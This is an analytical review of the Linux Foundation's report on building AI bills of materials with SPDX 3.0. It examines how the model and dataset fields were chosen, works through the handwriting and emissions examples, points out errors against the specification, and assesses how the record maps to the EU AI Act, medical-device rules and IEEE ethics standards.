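# The Linux Foundation report on AI bills of materials with SPDX 3.0

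## What the report argues and how its fields were chosen

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their origins, versions and licences. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) extends that list to the models and datasets in an AI system. In October 2024 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects and standards, published *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0*, a 70-page guide to creating AI BOMs. SPDX, short for System Package Data Exchange, is an open standard for bills of materials, which the Foundation also hosts.

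The report's four authors helped write the part of the standard they describe. Karen Bennet co-chairs the SPDX group in charge of AI and datasets and sits on AI committees at two standards bodies, ISO and IEEE. Kate Stewart works at the Linux Foundation. Gopi Krishnan Rajbahadur of Queen's University in Canada and Arthit Suriyawongkul of Trinity College Dublin are researchers, and Suriyawongkul's page, *AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM)*, lists both the report and his contributions to the standard. All four also co-wrote *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026), a software engineering conference paper that gives the fullest account of how the standard came about. Nearly everything known about the design choices therefore comes from the people who made them, although anyone can check their account against the working group's recorded meetings.

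### SBOMs, SPDX and the trouble with package lists

The current official description of an SBOM is in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner agencies. CISA calls an SBOM a nested inventory because it lists a program's components, the components of those components, and so on. When someone discovers a flaw in one version of a library, a company with good SBOMs can search them to find every product that contains that version. This works only if the records have a uniform structure that software can read, since a large organisation runs too much code for people to check by hand.

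The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, which comes from the security foundation OWASP. The Linux Foundation's community developed SPDX, and ISO and IEC adopted it as an international standard in 2021. Version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, divides the format into profiles. The Core profile contains the definitions that all records share, and each additional profile adds fields and rules for one subject, such as licensing, security or software builds. Version 3.0 also introduced the AI and Dataset profiles. The 2021 standard covers an older version of SPDX without them, while the ISO/IEC draft revision has conformance rules for both.

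An ordinary package list leaves out important information about an AI system. Suppose a company sells a customer-support chatbot. Its SBOM will list the web framework, the numerical library and dozens of smaller packages, each with a version number. The model may appear as one large file or be missing. The list doesn't show what text the developers trained the model on, whether that text contained personal data, or which earlier model they started from. Two chatbots with identical package lists can behave quite differently because their developers trained them on different data.

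Licences cause a separate problem, because a lawyer who reads only the licences of the software packages will miss restrictions on the model. Open-source code licences generally allow any use, but some models come with behavioural-use licences. These let people copy and modify the model but forbid particular applications, such as surveillance, and they often bind anyone who builds on it.

Rajbahadur and colleagues also point out that developers pre-train a model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific body of data), deploy it and then often fine-tune it again. Each round produces a new version with its own history and obligations. CISA now accepts the basic premise that AI systems may need elements beyond the standard minimum. It leaves those elements out of its own document and refers readers to guidance on SBOMs for AI that it published with its G7 partners in May 2026.

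### What an AI BOM should reveal

Bennet and her co-authors propose adding five kinds of information to the SBOM: algorithms, data collection methods, frameworks and libraries, licensing, and compliance with standards. Stewart gave the reason in a 2024 podcast interview listed on SPDX's *Publications* page, saying of the supply chain that "it isn't just software and hardware anymore, it's now realistically data."

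The report addresses the needs of developers, users, lawyers and regulators, who would look for different things in the record. A developer choosing a model wants to know how its makers built it and what data they used. Someone using the finished system is more interested in its known limits and biases. A lawyer cares about the licences, including those on the datasets, and a regulator will look for the intended purpose and for evidence that the supplier followed the relevant standards. The record should also reveal risks in much the same areas. SPDX's summary of Stewart's 2025 talk to users of the PyTorch machine-learning library lists licensing, security and bias in the training data.

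Model cards and datasheets, which describe models and datasets for human readers, already answered many of these questions. In 2023 Rajbahadur and a colleague, King Gao, gave a conference talk that asked why these were not enough. The answer in the 2026 paper is that such documents isolate the AI from the software around it, although the AI is usually a small fraction of the whole system. An AI BOM keeps the model, the data and the code in one set of linked records. The best reason to put this information in a bill of materials is that those links can be searched. If the owner of a dataset withdraws it over a privacy complaint, somebody relying on model cards has to read every card and hope that each one names its training data. A search of linked records could return each model trained on that dataset and each product that contains one of those models.

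It depends, though, on someone having recorded the information, and auditors often cannot find it in open model repositories. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite research showing that over 60% of the models and 70% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository, lack a complete model card. They add that even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, image datasets researchers have used for well over a decade, do not fully disclose where their data came from.

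These figures are better evidence for the problem the report describes than for the solution it proposes. The developers who left their model cards half empty already had a place to put the missing information. A better format makes recorded information easier to find, compare and pass along, and it gives buyers something definite to ask for in a contract. However, it cannot recover the origin of photographs if nobody recorded it at the time. The claim that AI BOMs make supply chains more transparent therefore holds where suppliers have the facts and a reason to share them. The choice of fields has to be judged with that condition in mind.

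### From 103 candidates to 36 fields

The SPDX community formed an AI working group in 2021. The group met online for an hour a week, was open to anyone, and made decisions by consensus. Most members in the first year or so joined through personal invitations and word of mouth, and the group started a public mailing list on 7 June 2022. Members included product managers, academics, developers and licensing lawyers.

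By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 different participants. Rajbahadur and colleagues accurately write of over 90 contributors, but only 20 people attended more than six meetings, and these regulars must have done most of the work. The paper reports that some people left when their employers' priorities changed, others arrived late to work on one phase, and important tasks stayed unfinished until the group set up a rotating core with the authority to decide. This is not unusual for a volunteer standard, but it means that "community consensus" here was often agreement among a small number of specialists.

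The members began in early 2022 by listing everything that might be worth recording, then refined the list against existing documentation formats. They evaluated 103 candidate fields and kept 36. Each field they kept had to be relevant to the aims of an AI BOM and have a workable representation, and the group had to agree that it was necessary. The paper assigns 20 of these fields to the AI profile and 18 to the Dataset profile. That adds up to 38, presumably because two fields are in both profiles, though the paper does not explain the difference.

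Most of the fields are optional. The AI profile requires five and the Dataset profile six, which the group chose because they were the most likely to exist already in real projects while still meeting the needs of regulators or auditors. All five of the AI profile's required fields come from the general Core and Software profiles. A supplier can therefore produce a conforming record of a model, with its source, version and purpose, and leave every AI-specific field blank, so conformance alone doesn't show that the supplier has been open about the model.

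From 8 May 2023, the group ran a year-long public consultation on two release candidates (near-final drafts). It invited people who build SBOM tools to propose changes in the specification's public repository. They submitted only 20 proposals on the AI and dataset material, and the group accepted 16 after discussion. Toolmakers are well placed to spot a field that will not work in software, but they are less likely to notice that it omits something a patient or a loan applicant would care about.

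Conversations at conferences and with neighbouring projects seem to have changed the design more. OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project on licence compliance, asked for a way to state which standards a model or dataset already meets, because auditors need to know, and the group added a field for it. At a 2023 panel in North America, somebody asked whether software could query the fields for energy consumption and performance metrics. The fields then held free text, so "about 40 kWh" and "fairly low" would have been equally valid entries, and no program could have ranked them. The group replaced the free text with structured types.

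A third change, by contrast, merged model lineage and data lineage into a single field on how the data was collected. Discussions in Japan in 2022 had convinced the group that tracking the two separately would put people off. The single field takes less effort to fill in, but it records lineage in less detail, and tracking lineage is nearly the whole purpose of a supply-chain record.

### What the working group left out

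The report compares the new fields with those of datasheets, model cards and FactSheets, a format that IBM researchers devised for describing AI services. It dates this comparison to May 2022, while Rajbahadur and colleagues say the analysis began that July. Either way, it took place well before the profiles were final.

The group left out several items from the older formats, dropping some and deferring others to later versions. These include datasheets' questions about who funded a dataset and whether anyone carried out an ethical review, and model cards' results by subgroup, such as age or sex. They also include FactSheets' coverage of third-party testing and of monitoring for drift, which is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a model meets in use diverges from its training data. The group also deferred fields for how a system is configured and deployed, because it considered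 the information complicated to capture.

Bennet and her co-authors defend the short list by arguing that organisations would not adopt a burdensome standard. The 2026 paper offers some support for this argument. Early drafts tried to capture every detail of an AI system, and practitioners consistently objected because most organisations do not keep such detailed records. A complete AI BOM for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes. The authors also quote a field study in which one organisation admitted to "a real fear" of adopting principles it could not live up to. They concluded that they should start with a small core that people would use and add to it as habits improved.

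This position is sensible, and the history of heavyweight standards supports it, but the evidence from Hugging Face is weaker than the report suggests. The report takes the incomplete model cards as a sign that people don't fill in long forms. The cards could equally show that people skip whatever is optional, in which case the 15 optional AI fields and 12 optional dataset fields would be left blank too. A shorter form helps only if length is the problem. If people are skipping optional fields, a customer, regulator or employer has to insist that they fill them in.

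The omission of funding and drift monitoring seems tolerable. The record already names a dataset's originator and supplier, which will often lead an investigator to the funding source. Drift happens after release, so a monitoring log would be a better place to record it than a bill of materials.

Results by subgroup are harder to do without, because overall accuracy can hide large differences between users. A classifier that is right 96% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 76% of the time for the remaining tenth has an overall accuracy of 94%, even though its error rate is six times as high for the remaining tenth. SPDX 3.0 has one field for known biases, which the group chose over a catalogue of every possible kind of bias. The field is only for documented biases, so a developer who measured the gap can report it there. If the field is blank, the reader can't tell whether the developer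 checked for bias. CISA's minimum elements for SBOMs include explicitly marking unknown information, and this practice is arguably more important for AI BOMs than for the SBOMs of ordinary software.

The lack of a dedicated field for third-party testing may be worse still. Suppliers will usually write their own AI BOMs, so a regulator or buyer who reads an accuracy figure or a safety assessment will want to know whether anyone else checked it. The report found a related gap when it compared the format with the EU's AI Act, which requires some registrations to name the parties involved in testing. Ethical review is a milder case of the same problem, since it is also a check by someone other than the supplier.

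Bennet and her co-authors admit that they missed fields added to model cards after their comparison, including "fine-tuned from model", which names the base model that a developer adapted. This may have seemed a minor detail in 2022, but from 2023 onwards, as companies began to build on large general-purpose models made by others, the base model became perhaps the most important component in many AI systems, because its training data, weaknesses and licence conditions can all carry over. SPDX 3.0 has a field for the energy used in fine-tuning but no specific field for the base model. Suppliers can still record the base model with a general link between two packages or in a comment, but they will do so in different ways, and a search may miss some of these records.

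This gap most weakens the claim of supply-chain transparency because it concerns the chain itself, and it is the one the group has moved to repair. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe plans for version 3.1 to track fine-tuning lineage, along with prompts and AI agents, which participants in the 2022 discussions hardly anticipated. SPDX announced the first release candidate of 3.1 for review on 26 January 2026. A few days later, *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) listed the AI and Dataset profiles among those updated and reported that the number of link types between records had grown from 59 to 76, with a second release candidate still to come.

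## What the record contains, with two worked examples

An AI BOM in SPDX 3.0 is a collection of records for models, datasets, files, people and organisations, with typed links (relationships) between them. Each record has a unique identifier, and each link specifies the record it starts from and the record or records it leads to.

### How the parts fit together

The SPDX 3.0.1 specification (SPDX, 2024) defines its record types in layers. The Core profile supplies the record's identifier, author and creation time. The Software profile adds packages, which have a name, a version and a download location. AIPackage adds 15 fields for AI to the software package, and DatasetPackage adds 13 for data. Toolmakers can therefore reuse much of their existing code for ordinary packages.

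An AIPackage can describe either a trained model or a whole AI application. Some fields suit one better than the other. For example, learning rates apply to a model, while human involvement in decisions concerns the application. A company whose product uses three models could write four linked records, one for the product and one for each model, or put everything into one record. Both would conform, but a customer looking for one of those models would find it reliably only in the linked version.

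Datasets have their own profile because several models may share a dataset, people also use datasets for work unrelated to AI, and the organisation that collected the data often isn't the one that trained the model. A model record must therefore name a supplier, and a dataset record must name an originator.

Separate dataset and model records also show who did what. The dataset field dataPreprocessing describes how the dataset's creators cleaned the raw data, while the model field modelDataPreprocessing describes what the model's developers did to the data before training. A similar pair of fields covers sensitive personal information. A program could flag a model marked "no" that links to a dataset marked "yes", and a reviewer could then ask whether the developers removed the personal details before training.

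The links that matter most for AI are trainedOn and testedOn, which run from a model to a dataset. Other links include dependsOn, which connects a model to the software it needs, and contains, which connects a package to its files. SPDX's *AI*, the reference page for the profile, has only two conformance rules about links, and both concern licences. A supplier can therefore publish a conforming record of a model with no trainedOn link, and a search for every model trained on a withdrawn dataset would miss that model.

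Software support is optional in the same way. A tool can conform to the AI profile without supporting the Dataset profile, so a buyer who wants to trace training data has to ask for both.

### Declared and concluded licences

Every model and dataset record must have exactly one hasDeclaredLicense link and exactly one hasConcludedLicense link. The declared licence is the one stated in the package itself, for example in a licence file or a readme. The concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies after looking at the evidence. Under a document from the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium that works with SPDX, a statement on the project's website doesn't count towards the declared licence, but the record's author can use it to reach the concluded one.

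Suppose a developer publishes a model file without a licence, but the project's website offers the model for research only. The declared licence is "none" and the concluded licence is the research licence. Or suppose the package includes a permissive licence, but the developer adapted someone else's model whose licence forbids use for surveillance. The declared licence is the permissive one, but the record's author may conclude that the restriction carries over. In either case, a lawyer reviewing the record can start with the entries that differ.

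The rule guarantees that the links exist, but they may provide little information. SPDX has one value for "there is no licence" and another, NoAssertion, for when the author makes no claim. The author may have investigated without reaching a conclusion, never looked, or chosen not to reveal the answer. A record with NoAssertion for both licences still conforms, and a program reading it can't distinguish a hard legal question from one nobody examined.

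### What software can check

Of the 28 fields that the AI and Dataset profiles define themselves, seven offer fixed choices, six hold numbers or key-value pairs, and 15 are free text. SPDX checks records against a JSON schema, which sets out the permitted structure of a file, and a SHACL model, which does the same for a network of linked records. On its *Examples* page, SPDX asks contributors to run a validator before they submit anything. These checks can catch a missing required field or a word where a number belongs, but not a false answer.

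Fields with fixed choices are the easiest to search. For autonomyType, the supplier enters "yes" if the system is fully automated, "no" if a human is involved in any of its decisions, or noAssertion. A program can then find every "yes" in a large inventory. However, a lender whose staff review one loan decision in a thousand would enter the same "no" as one whose staff make every decision.

The options for safetyRiskAssessment are serious, high, medium and low. They come from an EU method for assessing product safety and, according to SPDX, differ from the categories in the AI Act. The field doesn't record who made the assessment. For datasets, confidentialityLevel uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour scheme for sharing sensitive information, which runs from "clear" (anyone may have the data) through green and amber to red (named recipients only). The datasetAvailability field records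 whether people can download the data directly or must register, accept terms, send queries or run a script that collects it again from its original sources. Someone who runs the script a year later may get different data.

The only required field specific to datasets, datasetType, also takes its value from a fixed list. The 14 options include text, image, audio and noAssertion, so even for this field a supplier can conform without providing any information.

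Numbers allow more precise checks, though the six fields vary in structure. Energy consumption has the most. A supplier can give separate figures for training, fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model), each with a decimal quantity and a unit. In one of SPDX's examples, training took 36.5 kilowatt-hours and inference 0.042. A program can convert between kilowatt-hours and megajoules and rank models by training energy. It can't safely rank them by inference energy, because the format has no place to state whether the figure covers one query or a month of use. It also can't distinguish measurements from estimates, which SPDX permits too. Validators would also miss some wrong quantities, such as one in the specification's own explanation of the format, where 0.0042 kilowatt-hours is entered as 0.042, ten times too large.

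SPDX records performance metrics and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate) as key-value pairs. It stores both the key and the value as text and has no standard list of keys, so one supplier can write "accuracy: 0.94" and another "acc: 94%". Software can separate the key from the value, which it couldn't do with a paragraph, but somebody still has to work out that the two entries mean the same thing. A related field gives the decision threshold behind a metric, such as a probability of 0.5, above which a case counts as positive.

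The limitation field is free text, so software can check little more than whether the supplier wrote something. "Results may vary" would pass, as would "not tested on children's handwriting". The knownBias field is also free text, and it belongs to the dataset record. A developer who finds that a model is less accurate for some groups of people therefore has to report this under the model's metrics or limitations, where a search for knownBias will miss it.

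The free-text field informationAboutTraining creates a bigger problem. SPDX suggests using it to describe the training data, the algorithms, and techniques such as fine-tuning, so a supplier may name the dataset there and see no need to add a trainedOn link. A language model could extract the dataset's name from the text, but only if the supplier included it.

### A handwriting recogniser

The report's example model is SimpleHTR, an open-source program that reads handwriting. The record links SimpleHTR's word model to the IAM dataset, a collection of handwriting samples. At the address the report gives, SPDX lists a single document that demonstrates the dependsOn, trainedOn and testedOn relationships.

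The project's readme, *SimpleHTR*, describes a system built with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and trained on IAM. In the record, those two facts become a dependsOn link and a trainedOn link. The readme also reports that the model reads three quarters of the words in its validation set correctly, with a character error rate of around 10%. Both figures fit the metric field. The choice of key matters because entering the word figure as plain "accuracy" would make the model look worse than a rival whose developers had counted characters.

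Developers normally keep part of a dataset back for testing, since a model can score well on examples it has already seen. If trainedOn and testedOn both link to one record for the whole of IAM, a reader can't tell whether the developers kept the test images separate. An author can solve this by writing a dataset record for each part, though this takes more work.

The example is still a good argument for linked records. A package list would include TensorFlow but miss IAM, and a company would need to check the licences of both before selling the program.

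### A table of carbon emissions

The dataset example describes figures on carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases from Our World in Data, a publisher of research and statistics. The complete record, which Suriyawongkul wrote in May 2024, is in SPDX's examples repository and doesn't include a model. A DatasetPackage lists Our World in Data as the originator and contains two files, data.csv with the figures and codebook.csv with an explanation of each column. A "describes" link runs from the codebook to the data. Two more links give the declared and concluded licences, both CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution.

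Most of the fields with fixed choices are easy to fill in. The data is public, so its confidentiality is "clear" and its availability is directDownload. It contains no sensitive personal information. Under known bias, the record lists more complete data for some areas than for others. This is true and useful to a person, but a program cannot use it for comparisons.

The other entries are less consistent because the record describes a small excerpt under the name of the full dataset. The data file has only five rows, but the download location leads to Our World in Data's full repository. The stated size of 2,689 bytes fits the data file alone, although the package also includes a codebook several times larger. Neither file contains a licence notice, so the declared licence makes sense only if the package is the full repository. Suriyawongkul adds a comment that this is an excerpt, which a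 human reader will understand, but a program comparing the stated size with the download would find a mismatch.

Even the report's count of 80 data columns is off by one, since the table has 79. The codebook file has 80 lines after the heading, but one description contains a line break and takes up two of them, which is probably where the extra column came from. The error is trivial, but it's the kind people make when they fill in records by hand.

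More importantly, the SPDX record doesn't name the dataset's sources. It mentions only "various sources, including international organizations and research institutions", whereas the codebook names the source of each column, including the Global Carbon Budget for emissions and the Maddison Project Database for historical GDP. If the Maddison Project corrected its figures, a search of linked records would not show that this dataset used them. The format allows a separate, linked record for each source, but the guide's own example doesn't include any, even though the dataset is unusually well documented. Suppliers who copy the example will probably leave out their sources too.

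The record also omits checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. SPDX has an optional field for checksums, and without one a user can't confirm that the file they downloaded is the one the record describes. This hardly matters for a table of emissions, but a checksum is one of the first things a security team would want for a model that runs inside a company's systems.

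### What the small examples leave untested

Bennet and her co-authors avoided an example on the scale of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. This was reasonable, because a complete record of such a large system would be far too long for readers of a guide to follow. No outsider could have completed the record anyway, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data when it released the model.

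Large models raise problems that neither example covers. A dataset record must have exactly one originator, which works for Our World in Data. For text from millions of websites, whoever fills in the record would presumably name the company that collected the text and leave out the people who wrote it. Large models also often pass through several companies, each of which may regard its data as a trade secret. An outsider wrote the emissions record from public information, which is a fair test of whether the fields can hold the facts, but not of what a supplier will enter when the facts are embarrassing or commercially valuable.

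The examples also do not cover the whole format, which SPDX acknowledges is true of its repository in general. For instance, the fields on anonymisation and sensors do not apply to the emissions record.

### Where the guide differs from the specification

The report has several inconsistencies, including in the number of required fields. The text gives five for a model and six for a dataset, while the tables list 10 and 11. Both pairs of numbers have a basis in the specification. The smaller numbers cover only the fields that the AI and Dataset profiles add, while the larger ones also include the fields every package needs and the two licence links.

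| Origin of the requirement | Model (AIPackage) | Dataset (DatasetPackage) |
|---|---|---|
| Every package | spdxId, creationInfo, name | spdxId, creationInfo, name |
| AI or Dataset profile | suppliedBy, packageVersion, releaseTime, downloadLocation, primaryPurpose | originatedBy, builtTime, releaseTime, downloadLocation, primaryPurpose, datasetType |
| Licence links | hasDeclaredLicense, hasConcludedLicense | hasDeclaredLicense, hasConcludedLicense |
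| Total | 10 | 11 |

A supplier who fills in only the five or six fields will produce an invalid record. The report's longer lists are also slightly wrong, even though their totals match. Both omit creationInfo, which identifies the record's author and date, so a record based only on these tables will fail validation. The model table instead lists build time, which is optional for models. A supplier who doesn't know when a model was built might delay the record or guess a date unnecessarily.

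The dataset table has packageVersion in place of creationInfo. packageVersion is also optional, and the emissions record omits it. An auditor who used the report's table as a checklist would wrongly reject the report's own example. Asking for a version is still good practice, particularly for data that changes every year, but it goes beyond what the standard requires.

The tables also have "buildTime" where the specification has "builtTime". The two are easy to confuse because the Build profile has fields called buildStartTime and buildEndTime. A strict validator should reject the misspelt name, while a more lenient program may ignore it and lose the date. The error is worse in a dataset record, which is invalid without builtTime. A later change to the specification doesn't explain the error, because the emissions record, written for version 3.0.0 five months before the report came out, already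 has the correct spelling.

The report's short code samples cause a similar problem because they omit prefixes that the file format needs. For example, a download location appears as "downloadLocation" when the file should have "software_downloadLocation". The minimal example on the SPDX working group's website and the emissions record both include the prefixes. Anyone writing a first AI BOM would do better to copy one of those and run the validator on the result.

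The working group's total of 36 fields does not match its separate counts for the two profiles. The specification shows that the profiles share three fields (releaseTime, downloadLocation and primaryPurpose), not two, which leaves 35 distinct fields. The mismatch does not affect anyone filling in a record, but a researcher measuring how completely suppliers use the format should count from the specification. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* appeared again as a preprint in April 2025, and its page lists only that first version, with no later correction.

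## How the report maps the record to laws and ethical standards

Bennet and her co-authors present legal compliance as one of the main uses of an AI BOM. They compare the format with the EU's AI Act, US and EU medical-device rules, and a series of IEEE ethics standards. For each, they list the information that must be documented, then look for an SPDX field that can hold it. If they find one, they count the requirement as covered.

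However, the mapping concerns only the format of the record, so it can't show whether a company has filled in a field truthfully or complied with the law. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act will require it to register the software's intended purpose, and SPDX has a field for this. The company might write that the software "helps recruiters organise applications" when it actually rejects half of them before anyone reads them. Or it might describe the purpose accurately but skip the check for bias against women in the training data that the Act also requires.

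The law makes a similar distinction. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, fines for companies that give the EU's AI Office misleading answers are set by a different provision from fines for companies that break the Act's other rules.

The report is inconsistent about how much it claims. Its heading is "Ensure Compliance", but a table caption refers to "(partial) compliance", which is more accurate. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024), which announced the report, called AI BOMs a promising solution for compliance but warned that many are incomplete or inaccurate.

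According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, Suriyawongkul and Bennet carried out the analysis, and their two co-authors reviewed it. All four know the fields well, but an outsider might have been quicker to notice when a field didn't fit. They also concentrated on the clauses they considered most relevant to software supply chains, which partly explains the high coverage they report.

### Registration under the EU AI Act

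The AI Act bans some uses of AI, places extensive duties on "high-risk" systems and much lighter ones on most others. The report examines two of its articles. Article 49 requires companies to register many high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. Article 60 requires companies to register tests they run in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme that a public authority supervises. Two annexes to the Act list the information companies must enter.

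When the report came out, these annexes had more than 30 numbered points, with a lot of repetition. The report condenses the requirements into 14 items in four groups: identification, system details, verification details and application details. The items include the provider's contact details, the system's intended purpose, its classification and the testing plan. The report marks 13 of the 14 as covered.

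The system's name and supplier are already required fields in SPDX, and the supplier's own record can hold contact details. The intended purpose is harder to record. The required field primaryPurpose accepts only technical types from a fixed list, such as "model", "application" and "library". The company with the hiring software would have to describe what the software is for in informationAboutApplication, an optional free-text field. A record can therefore conform to SPDX without including the intended purpose, which is one of the most important facts in the registration.

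Depending on the system, the Act also requires whole documents: a copy of a certificate from an outside assessor, the company's declaration that it complies, and the instructions for use. A bill of materials can only link to these. Counting a link as coverage is reasonable, since a regulator who follows it will find the document, but the link doesn't show whether the certificate is still valid or applies to the current version of the software.

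The parties involved in real-world testing are the one item without a field. If the company tests its hiring software with two employers, it must name them when it registers the test. SPDX can record both employers and their contact details, but it has no specific link to show that they took part in the test, since testedOn links only to datasets. The company could name the employers in a comment, where a person would find them but a program might not.

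The score of 13 out of 14 is less informative than it looks, because registration requires very little information about training data, the main thing an AI BOM adds to an SBOM. The Act requires far more in the technical documentation for high-risk systems under Article 11, which must describe, where relevant, the origin of the training data and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned it. Comparing SPDX with those requirements would have tested the Dataset profile much better. It would probably also have produced a lower score, since the documentation must explain design choices and testing in detail.

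### Two meanings of "high risk"

The Act also requires companies to know which legal category their system belongs to. These categories depend mainly on what a system is for and which product laws apply to it. SPDX's safetyRiskAssessment field, which looks like the natural place to record the category, instead uses levels from product safety, where assessors consider how likely and how severe an injury would be.

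The hiring software is high-risk under the Act because Annex III lists recruitment as a sensitive use. It is very unlikely to injure anyone physically, so a product-safety assessor could reasonably rate it "low". If the company enters "high" to match the Act, it will mislead a customer who compares the software with a power tool. SPDX also has no level equivalent to the Act's prohibited category.

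A product's legal category can change even if the product stays the same. The European Union revised the definition of a "safety component" in 2026 because it thought the old one might put too many systems in the high-risk category. Some AI systems may therefore leave that category without becoming any less dangerous. A company needs to record the legal category separately, with the date and the reasons for its decision.

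### When the duties apply

The AI Act takes effect in stages. The 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's timetable, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the following dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most of the Act's other rules | 2 August 2026 |
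| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The date for registration is less clear than it appears in the table. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49, which contains the duty to register, is in Section 5. On a literal reading, that duty has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it depends on whether a system is high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are in Section 1, which is postponed. The sensible reading is that companies will have to register Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, so as of December 2026 they have about a year to prepare.

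The Act will apply to most systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. By comparing the AI BOMs for two versions of its hiring software, the company could show that it had used the same model and training data in both, or identify what it had changed. A lawyer would still have to decide whether a change was significant.

The amendments have also made part of the report's table out of date. Its "System classification" row relies on a clause that required providers to summarise in the EU database why they considered a system on the Annex III list not to be high-risk. The European Union deleted that clause, so a company that follows the table will think it has to submit a summary that is no longer required. Providers must still document their assessment and show it to authorities on request.

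The missing field for testing partners may now matter to more companies, because the amendments extend Article 60 beyond the uses in Annex III to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The report's mapping also leaves out documentation duties that already apply. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training content, and most must also keep technical documentation. A company deciding in late 2026 whether an AI BOM would help with the AI Act should probably start with these duties.

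Using SPDX doesn't give a company any special legal protection either, and even a company with a perfect SPDX record would still have to show that it complied with the Act. The Act presumes that a company complies with the corresponding rules if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The European Parliament reports that only one such standard for the Act had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

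### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its cybersecurity guidance probably matches the report's approach most closely, because US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to include an SBOM in their applications to the agency since 2023. A manufacturer that already produces an SPDX file for the FDA could add records for its models and datasets without adopting a new format.

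The report lists nine items from the FDA's guidance, covering the software package, the model and the data. It assigns three of them to "comment", a general field that can hold any text. This field is also available for ordinary software and existed before SPDX had an AI profile, so the new profiles add nothing for those three items. Almost any format with a space for notes could cover them too.

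Rajbahadur and colleagues say the format captures every required element from the US and EU device rules they examined. They admit that this is partly because the rules rely on summaries and descriptions, which fit into free-text fields such as comment and informationAboutApplication, and they add that this may limit traceability and automation. An FDA reviewer assessing one application can read the comment, but a hospital with several hundred devices will have more trouble finding every model that was never tested on children, because one manufacturer may mention this in a comment and another under limitations.

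The comparison covers European law in much less detail. The report gives a single row to Article 10 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which sets out most of a manufacturer's general obligations. Manufacturers must manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, monitor devices after sale and have enough financial cover to compensate injured patients. An AI BOM could supply part of the technical documentation and perhaps some of the evidence for managing risks, but it has nothing to do with financial cover. A single row can't show which obligations the record helps with, so it is of little use as a checklist.

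The heading for this part is also misleading. In the contents list of the report's Japanese edition, it attributes the requirements to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, but the European agency has only a limited role in regulating devices. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess most higher-risk devices, and a manufacturer would need to find out what its notified body wants to see.

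### The IEEE 7000 series

The IEEE 7000 series is a set of standards on ethical questions in technology design, which are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. Rajbahadur and colleagues compared SPDX with eight of them, on subjects including transparency, privacy, employers' use of data, fail-safe design and the effects of AI on wellbeing. They report that the format aligns with over 40 subclauses, or more than 90% of the total. But they also say they evaluated "over 40" subclauses, so a reader can't recalculate the percentage from these figures.

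A more basic difficulty is that many of these standards specify how to carry out a process or what a system must be able to do. IEEE 7001, on transparency, includes levels at which users can ask a system why it just did something. An AI BOM can record that a care robot has this function, but the robot meets the requirement only if it actually gives the user an explanation.

Some of the report's matches are also incorrect. The report maps ethical impact assessments to impactStatement, a field in SPDX's Security profile. According to SPDX's *impactStatement*, the field explains why a security vulnerability does not affect a product, although its name suggests a statement about a system's impact on people.

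The field belongs to a type of security notice called VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) explains that these notices give a product's status for a particular vulnerability. For example, a product may contain a library with a known flaw but never run the faulty code. The supplier can then mark the product as "not affected" and give the reason by choosing a standard justification or writing an impact statement.

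The SPDX specification requires the link that carries this statement to start from a vulnerability record. To follow the report's mapping, the company with the hiring software would have to create a record for a security flaw, declare that its product was unaffected, and give its ethical assessment as the explanation. A validator might accept this because the field can hold any text. Security software would then treat an assessment of discrimination as a reason to ignore a vulnerability. The company would do better to publish the assessment as a separate document and link to it from the model's record.

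The working group had left out a field for ethical review, so whoever made the table probably had to look elsewhere for a match.

A second example comes from IEEE 7014, which deals with emulated empathy, meaning technology that detects people's emotions or responds to them as if it understood them. The report maps a clause on users' control over this technology to autonomyType, which records whether a system makes decisions without human involvement. A companion chatbot that guesses a user's mood from their messages may be fully automated whether or not the user can switch the mood detection off, so its maker would enter "yes" in both cases, and the answer would not show whether users have that control.

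The table also gives clause 5.2 of IEEE 7014 different contents in different rows. The clause may deal with several subjects, or one of the rows may have the wrong number. An auditor would need to check the standard to find out which requirement each row refers to.

These are only a few rows of a long table, and other matches are more natural. For example, SPDX's fields for sensitive personal information and anonymisation methods clearly suit a privacy standard such as IEEE 7002. But the errors above come from reading field names without their definitions, and the count of matched subclauses includes them. The figure of over 90% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how much the format can record about the chosen clauses.

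Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge that the format does not cover some areas at all, including the governance of data about children and students, robots that nudge people towards particular behaviour, and environmental and social governance. A company that makes a tutoring robot for schools could face questions in all of these areas, and it would need to document its answers outside the AI BOM's dedicated fields.

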